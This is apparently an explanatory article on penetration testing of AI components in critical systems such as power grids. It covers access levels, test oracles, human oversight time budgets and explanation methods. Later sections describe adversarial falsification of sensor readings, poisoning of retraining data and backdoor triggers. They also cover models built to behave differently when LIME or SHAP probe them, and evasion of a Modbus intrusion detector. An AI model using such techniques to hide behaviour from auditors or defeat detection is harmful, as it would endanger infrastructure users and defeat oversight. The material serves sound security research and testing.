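# Black-box penetration testing of AI components in critical systems

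## What is a penetration test of an AI component?

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to make a system fail or misbehave using the methods an attacker would use. Security teams routinely run such tests on computer networks and software. Some researchers have argued that AI components, the learned parts of larger systems, should be tested in the same way. They see the greatest need in critical systems such as power grids, industrial plants, aircraft and vehicles, whose failure can injure people or interrupt an essential service. They propose that the tester work from outside, sending inputs to the component and observing its outputs.

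Penetration tests in general do not require testers to work from outside. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists several definitions of *penetration testing*. In one, evaluators mimic real-world attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network. In another, assessors receive all available documentation, including source code.

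### A function fitted to data

Many AI components in critical systems belong to operational technology, which NIST defines as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. Examples include industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems. Some modern controllers already run small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or keep a process in a known safe state, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies.

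A grid operator might install a neural network to prevent blackouts. Ten times a second, the network takes in 400 measurements from across the grid, such as voltages, frequencies and power flows, and outputs a command to disconnect certain loads or none. Engineers call these disconnections load shedding. Cutting off some customers at the right moment can keep a local fault from spreading to everyone.

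The operator is invented, but its network closely resembles research prototypes. In *Scalable Learning for Optimal Load Shedding Under Power Grid Emergency Operations*, Zhou, Park and Zhu (2021) trained neural networks that let each load centre react to a fault using only local measurements, and tested them on a standard grid of 14 buses (a bus is a junction where lines, generators and loads meet). *Adaptive Load Shedding for Grid Emergency Control via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a network that uses voltage readings to issue one shedding action a second, in simulations of grids with up to 68 buses. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Load Shedding of Power Systems* (2020) presents a safer variant, also in simulation, and states that learned control of this type usually cannot guarantee the safety of the system it controls.

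Mathematically, such a network is a function. It turns 400 numbers into an order through several layers of simple arithmetic, and the arithmetic contains thousands or millions of adjustable numbers, the weights. Nobody sets the weights by hand. In supervised learning, the most common method, engineers assemble *n* examples, each of which pairs a set of readings *xᵢ* with the order *yᵢ* that they hold to be right. A training program then adjusts the weights *w* to make the average loss small:

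(1/*n*) · Σ loss(*h_w*(*xᵢ*), *yᵢ*)

Here *h_w*(*xᵢ*) is the order that the network gives for the readings *xᵢ*, and the loss measures how far that order is from *yᵢ*. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) states that the fitted function should resemble the true relation *C* between inputs and correct answers, with a small expected error on any valid data, including data not used in training. Reinforcement learning, the method behind the 68-bus prototype and the safer variant, replaces the labelled orders with rewards for good outcomes, but still produces a function from readings to actions.

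The trained network contains no rules that a reviewer could read and approve, such as "if the voltage at substation 12 drops below 90 per cent, disconnect feeder 7". The training examples can also cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Even if each of the 400 measurements could take only ten values, there would be 10⁴⁰⁰ combinations.

### How much the tester can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts evaluations by the evaluator's access. With black-box access, a tester designs inputs, sends them and analyses the outputs. With white-box access, the tester can also see everything inside the system, including the weights, the values that pass between layers and the gradients (which show how the output would shift with a small change in each input), and can retrain the network. Grey-box access covers any degree of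 partial knowledge in between. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access to training data, source code, documentation and deployment details.

A black-box tester of the grid network submits 400 readings and receives an order, such as "disconnect". A grey-box tester might also learn that "disconnect" scored 0.51 and "do nothing" 0.49 before the software rounded the result. A white-box tester, who has the network's weights, could calculate which readings to change slightly, and in which direction, to switch the order to "do nothing".

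Authors draw the line between black-box and grey-box access differently. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) allows a black-box attacker to receive the model's confidence scores, whereas Casper and colleagues count the comparable probabilities of a language model as grey-box information. The stricter usage is more informative, because an attacker who sees a score of 0.51 learns that a small change to the input may flip the ranking, which the ranking alone would not show.

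The term "black box" is also ambiguous. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) applies it to any system whose model is either unknown or too complex to reason about explicitly. By that definition, a team with access to every weight of a large network can still treat it as a black box, because the network is too complex to reason about from its weights. Someone who calls a network a black box may therefore mean that they lack access to it or that they do not understand it, and the two problems have different remedies.

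### Telling a wrong output from a right one

Testers need a rule for deciding whether an output is wrong, which they call a test oracle. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a function that accepts or rejects a sequence of test inputs and observed responses. The function can be partial, meaning that it gives no verdict on some sequences. The paper measures oracles against an ideal one, the ground truth, which always gives the right answer but which nobody has except in trivial cases. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. According to the paper, an oracle cannot in general be both.

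Some failures of the grid network are obvious whatever the readings were, such as a crash or an order that names a substation that does not exist. It is much harder to judge whether the network should have shed 40 megawatts or 60 after a particular fault, because the operator installed it to answer that question. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a "particularly pernicious" form of the oracle problem, and one reason why some people call machine-learning systems untestable. Engineers could work out the correct order offline for a few thousand situations. For the rest, the tester has to rely on rules such as "never disconnect a hospital while supply exceeds demand", which can miss bad orders if they are unsound or raise many false alarms if they are incomplete.

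### Accuracy tests, safety validation, audits and penetration tests

Engineers and regulators already evaluate neural networks in several ways, which differ most clearly in who chooses the inputs and what counts as success.

| Evaluation | Who chooses the inputs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy test | Developers, who sample them from collected data | A low rate of wrong answers |
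| Safety validation | Engineers or a search program, working from a model of disturbances in the environment | No breach of a stated safety property after adequate search, or an acceptably low probability of one |
| Audit | An auditor, who may also examine data, documents and procedures | Model and methods meet set criteria |
| Penetration test | A tester who imitates an attacker within agreed limits | A workable way to cause a forbidden result |

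An accuracy test measures average performance over situations like those in the data. Suppose the grid network gave the right order in 99.9 per cent of the test cases. It issues ten orders a second, or 864,000 a day, so the same error rate in service would mean 864 wrong orders a day. That estimate assumes that future readings will resemble the collected ones, and Zhang and colleagues point out that test data usually fail to represent future data fully. The estimate also leaves out anyone who composes readings on purpose. The 0.1 per cent of failures could come from readings that the grid rarely produces in normal operation but that an intruder could supply at will.

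Safety validation comes closer to a penetration test. In the survey by Corso and colleagues, an adversary chooses a sequence of disturbances **x**, which drives the system through states *f*(**x**). Falsification, the search for any **x** for which *f*(**x**) violates the safety property, matches what a penetration tester does. But two of the survey's other tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure, depend on *p*(**x**), a model of how likely each disturbance is in the real environment. Lightning, equipment faults and swings in demand have such probabilities. An attacker, however, chooses **x** because it works, even if it would be very unlikely in nature. An operator who has shown that the network fails in one storm out of a million therefore still knows very little about how well it would withstand sabotage.

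Audits have a broader scope than the other activities. Casper and colleagues describe them as structured evaluations that identify risks and improve transparency by assessing how well models and methods meet specific criteria. An auditor might commission a penetration test as one piece of evidence, but might also find fault with the training data without sending the network any input.

### The argument of 2020

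*Penetration Testing Artificial Intelligence* (Tjoa, Buttinger and colleagues, 2020) makes the case for black-box penetration testing of AI in critical systems. The two-page article appeared in *ERCIM News*, a magazine that covers European research in computing. Simon Tjoa and Peter Kieseberg worked at St. Pölten University of Applied Sciences in Austria, and Christina Buttinger and Katharina Holzinger worked for the Austrian Armed Forces.

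Holzinger and Kieseberg had already taken up the problem of explanation in the same magazine in 2018, in *Can We Trust Machine Learning Results?* With two other co-authors, they proposed to replace the question in their title by another: can we explain how and why a result came about? Attackers hardly figured in that article. Holzinger, Mak and colleagues were concerned with courts, where they expected no judge to rely on evidence from a process that nobody can see through, and with European data protection law, under which a company might have to delete a person's data from a model that had learned from them. They wanted methods for retracing how a model arrives at a result. Two years later, Tjoa and colleagues asked what a security tester should do while such methods are missing. Their reasoning comes apart into three premises and a conclusion:

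1. Deep neural networks resist explanation. It often remains unclear what a network has learned, and usually nobody can gain a detailed understanding of why it gave a certain output.
2. People cannot review the decisions. In critical infrastructure many decisions are too urgent to wait for a human in the loop, a person who must approve each one, and many rest on more data than anyone could analyse by hand.
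3. Attackers can exploit both facts. AI components offer many points of attack, research on deceiving them is advancing fast, and manipulation can do great damage where nobody can explain the results.
4. Testers must therefore adopt an attacker's mindset and work from outside, provoking unwanted results with random inputs (fuzzing) and with nearby or extreme values.

The conclusion demands a penetration test and demands that it be done from outside, but the premises do not support both equally. If nobody can check an order before it takes effect, and somebody may profit from corrupting it, the operator has good reason to commission a hostile test before switching the network on, whether or not the tester can see the weights. Only the premise about explanation supports testing from outside, and the article backs it with a self-citation from 2018. The earlier text makes a milder claim, that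 insight into a model's internal workings is "still complicated" to obtain. That claim still held in 2025, when CISA and ASD's ACSC wrote that deep learning systems often operate opaquely and called it an open question whether the available explanation tools would be adequate for operational technology.

### The three-part process

Tjoa and colleagues then outlined a process that combines risk analysis, adversarial machine learning (the study of how to deceive or corrupt learned models) and ordinary penetration testing. Each covers a different part of the grid operator's installation.

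Risk analysis comes before any input reaches the network. The analyst asks what an attacker would gain, what damage could follow and which controls are already in place. For the grid, this means finding out which loads the network can disconnect, whether they include a hospital or a waterworks, who might want to cut their power, and which of the 400 measurements travel over links that an outsider could reach. Tjoa and colleagues complain that testers often overlook this step, although even a system's designers may not know how much harm manipulating it could do.

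Adversarial machine learning deals with the fitted function itself. If the analyst has concluded that an intruder could alter six of the 400 readings, the tester searches for values of those six that make the network shed load on a healthy grid, or shed none during a real emergency. Tjoa and colleagues advise testers to assume a well-equipped opponent who may have part of the training data or a running copy of the algorithm to practise on, a position they compare to a codebreaker's. Where a system learns from past decisions, they consider it vital to attack the underlying knowledge too. If the grid operator retrained its network every month on logged events, a tester would try to plant false events in the log, which security researchers call poisoning, and see whether the next month's network behaved differently.

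Ordinary penetration testing covers the platform, meaning the computers that run the neural network, the sensors and data lines that feed it, and the channel that carries its commands to the circuit breakers. For example, a tester checks whether someone can log in to a measuring device with a factory password or replace the file that holds the network's weights. NIST makes the same distinction in its taxonomy, which covers attacks on the learning system and leaves attacks on the platform to traditional cybersecurity.

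A finding from one strand often means little without findings from another. A set of six false readings that would black out a city poses little danger if no intruder can produce it, and a poorly protected sensor matters less if the network's commands hardly depend on it. The operator needs to know whether the dangerous readings come from the weak sensors, and a team that tests only the network or only the platform cannot find out.

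Tjoa and colleagues called their workflow a first draft that needs additional methods to fit it to specific systems. They offered it as a template for a basic level of security and cautioned that penetration testing can never guarantee that a system is secure. They reported no trial of the workflow on a working system. They also did not specify how many inputs a tester should send, which oracle to use to judge the outputs, or when to stop testing.

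## When is a decision too fast for a person to review?

Tjoa and colleagues gave no figures to support their premise that people cannot review many decisions in critical infrastructure. They accepted that a person can check an AI component's output in other fields, such as medicine, but argued that human intervention is impossible in self-driving vehicles.

A person may be unable to review a decision because it must take effect too soon, because there are too many decisions to review, or because the person cannot tell whether it is right. These obstacles have different remedies. A grid operator can hire more staff to check more decisions, but extra staff cannot approve an order within a tenth of a second. More time does little for a reviewer who has nothing to check the order against.

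### Approval, supervision and review afterwards

With a human in the loop, the system does not act until a person has read its output, judged it and replied. Under supervision, the system acts on its own while a person watches and can stop or reverse its actions. The supervisor has to notice an error and step in before the harm becomes permanent. Review afterwards relies on logs and may keep an accident from happening again, but it cannot prevent the first one.

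How much a supervisor can do depends on the type of error. If the grid network described earlier cuts off a suburb for no reason, a supervisor might restore power within minutes, and most households would suffer little harm. If the network fails to cut any power during a real emergency, the blackout may spread before anyone understands what has gone wrong.

### Time budgets from milliseconds to a month

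Faults on transmission lines leave the least time. When a short circuit occurs near a power station, the generator can no longer deliver its full power to the grid, but the turbine keeps driving it. The rotor speeds up and runs ahead of the other generators. Once protection equipment disconnects the faulty line, the rotor can slow down again, and it stays in step with the grid if

∫[δ₀ to δ₁] (*P_m* − *P_f*) dδ ≤ ∫[δ₁ to δ₂] (*P_a* − *P_m*) dδ

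Here δ is the angle of the rotor relative to the grid. It equals δ₀ when the fault begins and δ₁ when the line is disconnected. The rotor cannot recover beyond δ₂. *P_m* is the mechanical power from the turbine, while *P_f* and *P_a* are the electrical power the generator delivers during and after the fault. The left side measures the energy the rotor gains, and the right side measures the energy it can still lose. A longer fault increases the left side and reduces the right.

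A power system's critical fault clearing time is the longest that a fault can last without the system failing. *Determining generator fault clearing time for the synchronous zone of Continental Europe* (2017), a report from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, gives 150 milliseconds as an example of a standard limit. The equipment must detect the fault, pass signals between substations and open the circuit breaker within that time.

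Nobody approves such a disconnection, but engineers review the settings that produce it. According to ENTSO-E, they usually carry out stability studies outside the control room, sometimes a month ahead to allow for planned outages and sometimes two to five years ahead. They can then adjust the protection settings based on the results. This works because a conventional relay follows a short list of settings that an engineer can compare with a calculation. A neural network could do the same job as quickly, but engineers could not review its weights in the same way.

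Emergency braking leaves slightly more time. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers almost 14 metres a second. If it can slow by 8 metres per second every second, it needs 12 metres to stop. An obstacle 20 metres ahead therefore leaves 8 metres, or about 0.6 seconds, to start braking. A driver who took one second to respond would hit the obstacle at about 35 kilometres an hour.

The table compares these cases with slower ones. The braking figures come from the calculation above, and the maintenance case is a fictional example in the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC.

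| Decision | Time available | What a person can do in that time | Oversight that the time allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect a faulty transmission line | About 150 milliseconds | Nothing | Review of settings beforehand and of logs afterwards |
| Brake for an obstacle 20 metres ahead at 50 km/h | About 0.6 seconds | Very little; a one-second response comes too late | Review afterwards |
| Avoid another aircraft | 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach, depending on altitude | Begin a manoeuvre; designers allow 5 seconds for this | A pilot can refuse the instruction but has little time to check it |
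| Service a generator that may fail | 30 days | Inspect it and take separate measurements | Approval before action |
| Prepare the grid for a planned outage | About a month | Run simulations and compare options | Approval before action |

### How pilots respond to urgent instructions

Collision avoidance is the most informative of these cases because researchers have recorded how pilots respond during real flights. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which large passenger aircraft must carry, tracks nearby aircraft. When it predicts a dangerous approach, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. TCAS follows explicit rules and has no learned component, but it gives pilots a few seconds to respond to a machine's output, which is the situation that concerns Tjoa and colleagues.

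Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, explain that the designers of TCAS assumed a pilot would start to respond within 5 seconds and then accelerate vertically at a quarter of the acceleration due to gravity. A level aircraft would need another 3.1 seconds to reach the usual target vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. This leaves almost no time for someone else to review the advisory. Pilots must disengage the autopilot and follow the advisory promptly, even against an instruction from air traffic control, according to *Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*, guidance written by the airlines' trade association, IATA, and the European air navigation organisation, EUROCONTROL.

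Many pilots do not follow an advisory promptly and correctly. Drozdowski and Michalski (2020), in *What's going on up there?*, analysed radar data from more than nine million flight hours in the busiest part of European airspace. Eight seconds after the radar system received a report of an advisory, pilots had followed it correctly in 38 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent they had responded too weakly or not at all, in 34 per cent the aircraft was moving vertically in the wrong direction, and in 4 per cent they had overreacted. The true interval was up to 11 seconds, because the report could reach the radar three seconds late.

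At twelve seconds, the share of correct responses rose to 55 per cent. Some pilots evidently needed more time, although the comparison is imperfect because the later count left out advisories that had ended by then. EUROCONTROL expanded the study after receiving comments. The revised version, *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022), covers 1,176 advisories and adds a second method that allows for the aircraft's initial vertical speed and limited acceleration. In the worst categories, pilots still complied correctly in only about a third of encounters. Correct responses also left more vertical distance between the aircraft, which the first version could not establish.

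These rates measure compliance, however, and a pilot who does not comply may have decided not to. US crews may decline an advisory if they can see the other aircraft and keep clear of it, or if they believe that following it would be dangerous. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which 51 per cent of US advisories came while the aircraft were safely separated by 500 feet of altitude. In their own data on 80,955 encounters, compliance depended strongly on circumstances such as whether the aircraft was approaching one of two parallel runways and whether the advisory reversed its climb or descent. They could not measure how long pilots took to respond, because most of the radars updated only every 4.6 seconds.

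The cockpit data therefore suggest that a pilot with good independent evidence, such as a clear view of the other aircraft, can overrule a machine within seconds. The data also show how unreliable a trained person can be as the last step in an urgent action. Citing the poor compliance, Airbus promotes an autopilot and flight director function that helps crews follow advisories. This makes the response depend less on the pilot's timing.

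### Too many outputs and too little to check them against

Even a slow process can produce more outputs than people can read. If an engineer spent ten seconds on each of the grid network's 864,000 daily orders, the operator would need 100 engineers on duty at all times. Nearly all the orders would be to disconnect nothing, so the engineers could review only the disconnections, but they would then miss every case in which the network should have disconnected something and did not.

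Filtering can also produce mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. Suppose a maintenance model watches 1,000 generators, of which ten are about to fail. It detects nine of the ten but also raises a false alarm for 5 per cent of the healthy ones, or about 50. Engineers have ample time to inspect all 59 in a month, but they will find nothing wrong with about five out of six. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that false alarms distract operators and may lead them into further errors. The agencies advise owners to find out how a model's false positives compare with its rate of true positives.

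A reviewer may also trust the model too much, which psychologists call automation bias. According to the agencies, operators who depend on an AI component may miss safety information that the component has missed, and may lose the skill to run the equipment by hand. The guidance gives no figures for how often this happens. The radar studies recorded pilots who failed to follow a machine, so they could not show how many had followed one into an error.

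The agencies recommend giving staff other ways to check the output, such as vibration or temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. An engineer who measures a generator's vibration can judge whether it needs repair without knowing why the model flagged it. Independent checks also matter for security. If an intruder falsifies six of the grid network's 400 readings, and the engineer who approves its orders sees only those 400 readings, the intruder may deceive both the network and the engineer, in which case the engineer's review would add delay but very little protection.

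### The agencies' case for keeping people involved

Tjoa and colleagues accepted the speed of AI components and looked for a way to test them. CISA, ASD's ACSC and their partners instead urge caution with AI that directly influences control, because "problems can escalate before operators become aware of them". They advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop, and doubt that AI is reliable enough to make critical decisions in industry on its own.

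The advice is voluntary and falls short of a ban. In announcing the guidance, the NSA (2025), one of the partner agencies, summarised this part as a recommendation to include a human in the loop for critical decisions. That would be hard to apply to a fault that the equipment must clear in 150 milliseconds. The guidance is more specific about systems in which AI updates the control logic, the instructions that a controller follows. For these, the agencies recommend intervention points triggered by safety thresholds, readings from alternative sensors or changes of state.

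A water company, for example, might let a model adjust the pressure settings of its pumps. The controller would accept small changes automatically but hold any change that exceeded a fixed limit, conflicted with a separate pressure gauge, or would start or stop a pump. It would keep running on the old settings until an operator replied. This works only for a process that can safely continue while it waits, so it would not work for a car approaching an obstacle.

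Many of the AI uses the agencies list produce outputs that can wait for a person to review them. The agencies arrange their examples by the Purdue model, a standard scheme that divides industrial networks into levels. Field devices at level 0 mainly supply data. Level 1 includes the small models that already run on some local controllers, which are the clearest examples of AI close to direct control. At level 2, models monitor equipment for early signs of trouble and alert operators. At level 3, they predict maintenance needs and recommend actions, and at levels 4 and 5 they analyse data and support business processes.

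Most of these models advise people who still make the decision. However, the list mixes established and potential uses and does not count installations, so it does not show what share of AI components in service are advisory. That share may also change, because the agencies expect vendors to sell more devices with built-in AI that can modify control.

The premise of Tjoa and colleagues holds for fault protection, emergency braking and any load shedding that has to stop a disturbance within a second or so. It holds only partly for collision avoidance, because a pilot can sometimes refuse an instruction for good reason. For maintenance and outage planning, it holds only if staff have too many outputs to review or no independent evidence.

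Load shedding also shows that the time budget depends partly on the design. The grid operator could let its network open breakers directly. It could instead use the network to generate new settings for conventional relays once an hour, have an engineer approve them, and leave the relays to act in milliseconds when a fault occurs. Settings chosen an hour earlier may suit the actual fault less well than a fresh decision would, but the operator can estimate how much worse they perform in simulation before giving the network direct control.

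## Does an unexplained network force testers to work from outside?

A deep neural network can be open to testers even if nobody can explain what it has learned, so the lack of an explanation does not force them to work from outside, as Tjoa and colleagues reasoned it did. A system can also be closed to testers but simple. For example, a vendor might sell a sealed controller that follows five rules any engineer would understand if the vendor published them.

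### Attacking a network without understanding it

A tester who has the grid network's weights can search for falsified readings that change its order without knowing why one reading matters more than another. Let *S*(**x**) be the network's score for "disconnect" given the 400 readings **x**. Standard software can calculate the gradient, the 400 slopes ∂*S*/∂*x*₁ to ∂*S*/∂*x*₄₀₀, by working backwards once through the layers. If an intruder could falsify six readings, the tester shifts those six slightly in the directions that lower the score, recalculates the slopes and repeats until the order changes to "do nothing" or the readings reach their limits.

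A tester without the weights can estimate the same slopes by changing one reading at a time and comparing the scores. That takes 401 queries for all 400 readings, but only seven for the six that the intruder controls. A tester working from outside therefore needs few queries when few inputs are open to attack and the system returns a score. If it returns only the order, most small changes produce no visible difference, and the tester needs another search method. Having the weights helps far more when the input comes from a camera. A colour image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, so estimating one gradient this way would take about three million queries.

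### Reasons to test from outside

A vendor may refuse to release the weights. Casper and colleagues found that, as far as the public knew in January 2024, outside auditors of proprietary AI systems had mostly received black-box access and limited documentation. They describe how a vendor could instead let testers run any calculation on the network through an interface that prevents copying, which they call "de facto white-box" access. It could also admit testers to a secure room or bind them by contract. An operator is most likely to get such terms if it negotiates them before buying the controller.

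Outside testing also resembles some real attacks. In *Attacking Learning-based Models in Smart Grids*, his dissertation at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Sánchez Collado (2026) associates black-box attacks with external intruders who know little about the system, and white-box attacks with insiders. He recommends testing against both, and against attackers with partial knowledge, because an operator should not rely on keeping a design secret. He also expects attackers on the energy sector to be persistent, well resourced and often backed by states. Such an attacker may train a substitute network on stolen data, calculate gradients on it, and try the resulting inputs on the real network. A tester restricted to queries would have less to work with than this attacker, although Tjoa and colleagues themselves wanted testers to assume a well-equipped attacker.

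The case for outside testing is stronger where the type of model may change, because many internal tools suit only one type. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, traces a neural network's output back through its layers and does not work on a decision tree. A set of test inputs with a rule for judging the outputs still works after a vendor replaces a neural network with a decision tree. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) cites this independence from model type as one reason to make black-box access the minimum for any audit. Another reason it gives is that queries show how the actual system behaves in practice.

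Faults also arise in the software around the network, which may convert a voltage into the wrong unit, reuse an old reading when a sensor stops reporting, or send a correct order to the wrong circuit breaker. A tester who studies only the weights will miss these faults. Outside tests also show whether an attack found by studying the weights is physically possible. Sánchez Collado uses the term "inverse feature mapping problem" for the difficulty of turning altered model inputs back into real objects. For example, an intruder who wants a network to receive a certain number must find a data packet or sequence of packets that produces this number and that the receiving device will accept.

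### What a tester loses without the weights

Casper and colleagues consider queries useful but insufficient for a rigorous audit. The table below applies their classification of techniques to the grid network.

| Access | What it adds for the tester | Use on the grid network |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Test sets, hand-made attacks, searches without gradients, attacks transferred from another model | Send invented faults and record the orders |
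| Grey-box | Searches guided by the model's probabilities | See that "disconnect" has dropped from 0.9 to 0.6 and continue in that direction |
| White-box | Gradients, attacks on internal values, study of internal mechanisms, retraining | Calculate which six false readings lower the score fastest |
| Outside-the-box | Checks of training data, methods and source code | Discover that the training data contain no winter faults |

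Their central objection is that a black-box tester cannot try every possible input and has to guess which ones matter, so the results depend on the guesses. Testers can miss rare failures, especially ones that someone has hidden on purpose. For instance, an attacker can train a backdoor into a network, which is a response that only a particular trigger sets off. If the trigger is an exact combination of six readings, with 1,000 possible values each, a random query has one chance in 10¹⁸ of hitting it.

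Casper and colleagues also point out that a black-box tester cannot examine the parts of a system separately. If a filter in the grid controller rejects implausible readings before they reach the network, the tester may find no failures and credit the network instead of the filter. If an engineer later loosens the filter, those readings can reach the network and expose its weakness. A developer who knows the test cases can also correct the outputs for those cases without fixing the underlying fault.

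The paper concentrates on audits of large general-purpose systems such as language models. A grid controller with 400 inputs is easier to cover with queries, but it still has far too many input combinations to try, so the objection applies there too. White-box access also supports a stronger conclusion when the tester finds nothing because, as Casper and colleagues argue, white-box attacks are more reliable at finding unusual failures. Formal verification, which tries to prove a property for every input in a range, also starts from the weights.

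### How LIME, SHAP and saliency maps explain an output

Explanation methods try to reduce the ignorance that concerned Tjoa and colleagues. Most score how much each input influenced a particular output. Some need the network's weights, but LIME and SHAP, two of the best known, need only queries. A tester can therefore obtain an explanation without seeing the weights, and one who has the weights doesn't need an explanation to attack the network.

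A miniature controller with two inputs shows how they work. Let *v* be the drop in voltage and *f* the drop in frequency, each scaled from 0 on a healthy grid to 1 in a severe emergency. The controller calculates

*S*(*v*, *f*) = min(1, 0.8*v* + 0.6*f*)

and disconnects customers if the score exceeds 0.7. In a severe emergency both inputs equal 1. The sum is 1.4, so the score reaches its cap of 1 and the controller disconnects.

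A gradient-based saliency map shows how much the score would change if each input changed slightly. Here both slopes are zero, because a slight improvement in voltage or frequency leaves the sum above the cap. Integrated gradients, a variant designed to overcome this saturation, averages the slopes along a straight path from a baseline to the actual input. With the healthy grid as the baseline, the score rises for the first five-sevenths of the path and then stays at 1. Voltage receives 0.8 × 5/7, or about 0.57, and frequency 0.6 × 5/7, or about 0.43.

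SHAP borrows from game theory a method of dividing a payment among players who earned it together. It calculates the contribution φ of input *i* as

φ*ᵢ* = Σ [|*A*|! (|*N*| − |*A*| − 1)! / |*N*|!] · [*v̂*(*A* ∪ {*i*}) − *v̂*(*A*)]

where *N* is the set of all inputs, the sum runs over every subset *A* that leaves out *i*, and *v̂*(*A*) is the model's output when only the inputs in *A* are known. In the miniature controller, an unknown input can take its healthy value of 0. If voltage comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 0.8, and frequency adds the remaining 0.2. If frequency comes first, it adds 0.6 and voltage adds 0.4. The averages are 0.6 for voltage and 0.4 for frequency. With 400 inputs there are about 10¹²⁰ subsets, so practical versions have to estimate the result.

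LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, fits a simple model *g* to the complex model *f̂* near the input in question. It chooses the *g* that minimises

*L*(*f̂*, *g*, π) + Ω(*g*)

where *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f̂*, π gives more weight to nearby inputs, and Ω penalises complexity. The user has to decide what counts as nearby. If LIME changes the two inputs only slightly, the score stays at 1 and both influences come out as zero. If it switches each input between 0 and 1 and weights the four combinations equally, the best straight-line fit gives 0.6 and 0.4.

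| Method | Requires | Influence of voltage | Influence of frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Weights | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Weights | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| SHAP | Queries | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| LIME, slight changes | Queries | 0 | 0 |
| LIME, large changes | Queries | 0.6 | 0.4 |

All these numbers are correct, but they measure different things. The zeros show that slight falsification will not stop the controller from disconnecting. The larger numbers suggest where substantial falsification would work best. An intruder who hides the voltage drop lowers the score to 0.6 and prevents the disconnection, while one who hides the frequency drop lowers it only to 0.8. A tester who took the zeros to mean that neither input mattered would miss the voltage attack.

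### Explanations that barely depend on the network

The formula of the miniature controller is known, so anyone can check the explanations against it. With a real network, a plausible explanation may have little to do with the network's calculation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised a test for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of image classifiers, including a large network called Inception v3, with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so a saliency map that showed the reasons for a classification should have changed substantially.

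The maps from two methods, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, did not change no matter how many layers the researchers randomised. Guided backpropagation is like an ordinary gradient calculation, but it sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that outlines objects in a picture. They showed the outline of a bird whether or not the network could recognise birds.

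Plain gradients and ordinary GradCAM passed. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The bird remained visible in the map after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the correlation between the old and new pixel rankings fell to zero almost at once when the rankings distinguished positive from negative influences. An engineer who judged the map by its appearance would have missed the change.

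In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise them. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, as if the network had learned what digits look like.

Later work qualifies the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. In its experiments, networks learned to identify only one of two objects in each picture, such as a digit and a shape. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for a random network, so it passed the check. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reported that every method that leaves the gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. The evidence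 therefore counts against particular methods on particular tasks, not against all saliency maps.

Passing the test also shows only that a map depends on the weights, not that the map is right. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* acknowledges that nobody knows what the correct map would be. Explanations therefore have their own oracle problem. A tester who has the weights can at least repeat the randomisation on the network under test and discard any method whose explanations stay the same.

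### Models built to deceive LIME and SHAP

Guided backpropagation misled people by accident, but a dishonest developer can mislead them deliberately. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) did this in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* by exploiting how the two methods query a model. Both methods alter the input many times, and the altered inputs often look unlike real data, so a model can learn to recognise them. It then applies an objectionable rule to real cases and a harmless rule to the altered inputs, so the explanation describes the harmless rule.

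One demonstration used data on COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending. *SHLIME* (2025), which proposes a defence, reproduces charts from that work in which biased classifiers fool both LIME and SHAP. In a power grid, a vendor could use the same trick to hide that its controller always cuts off one poor district first. The controller would apply the unfair rule to measured faults and a fair one to the unnatural combinations of readings that LIME generates.

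The trick would also work against a penetration tester who sent random readings, since those look artificial too. A tester who suspects the trick can replay recorded events and compare the network's behaviour on them with its behaviour on generated inputs, or inspect the code and weights for a component that sorts real inputs from artificial ones. The attack requires a developer who wants to deceive, so an operator that trained its own network has less reason to fear it. The honest mistakes that Adebayo and colleagues found could still occur.

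### Explanations as a guide for attackers

An accurate explanation creates a different risk, because it shows an attacker which inputs to change. Sánchez Collado studied this risk in a laboratory that reproduces parts of an electricity grid. One target was a program that looks for attacks in traffic sent over Modbus TCP, a common protocol for industrial devices. He trained two classifiers, a support vector machine and a random forest (a collection of decision trees), on six features of each packet. The data contained 39,704 normal examples and 1,150 attacks.

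He assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the system. Measures of feature importance ranked the same two features highest for both classifiers, the Modbus address and the length of part of the message. He then changed only those two. For packets from a denial-of-service attack, which floods a device with connection requests, the support vector machine's detection rate fell from 94.8 per cent to zero and the random forest's fell from 94.8 to 1 per cent.

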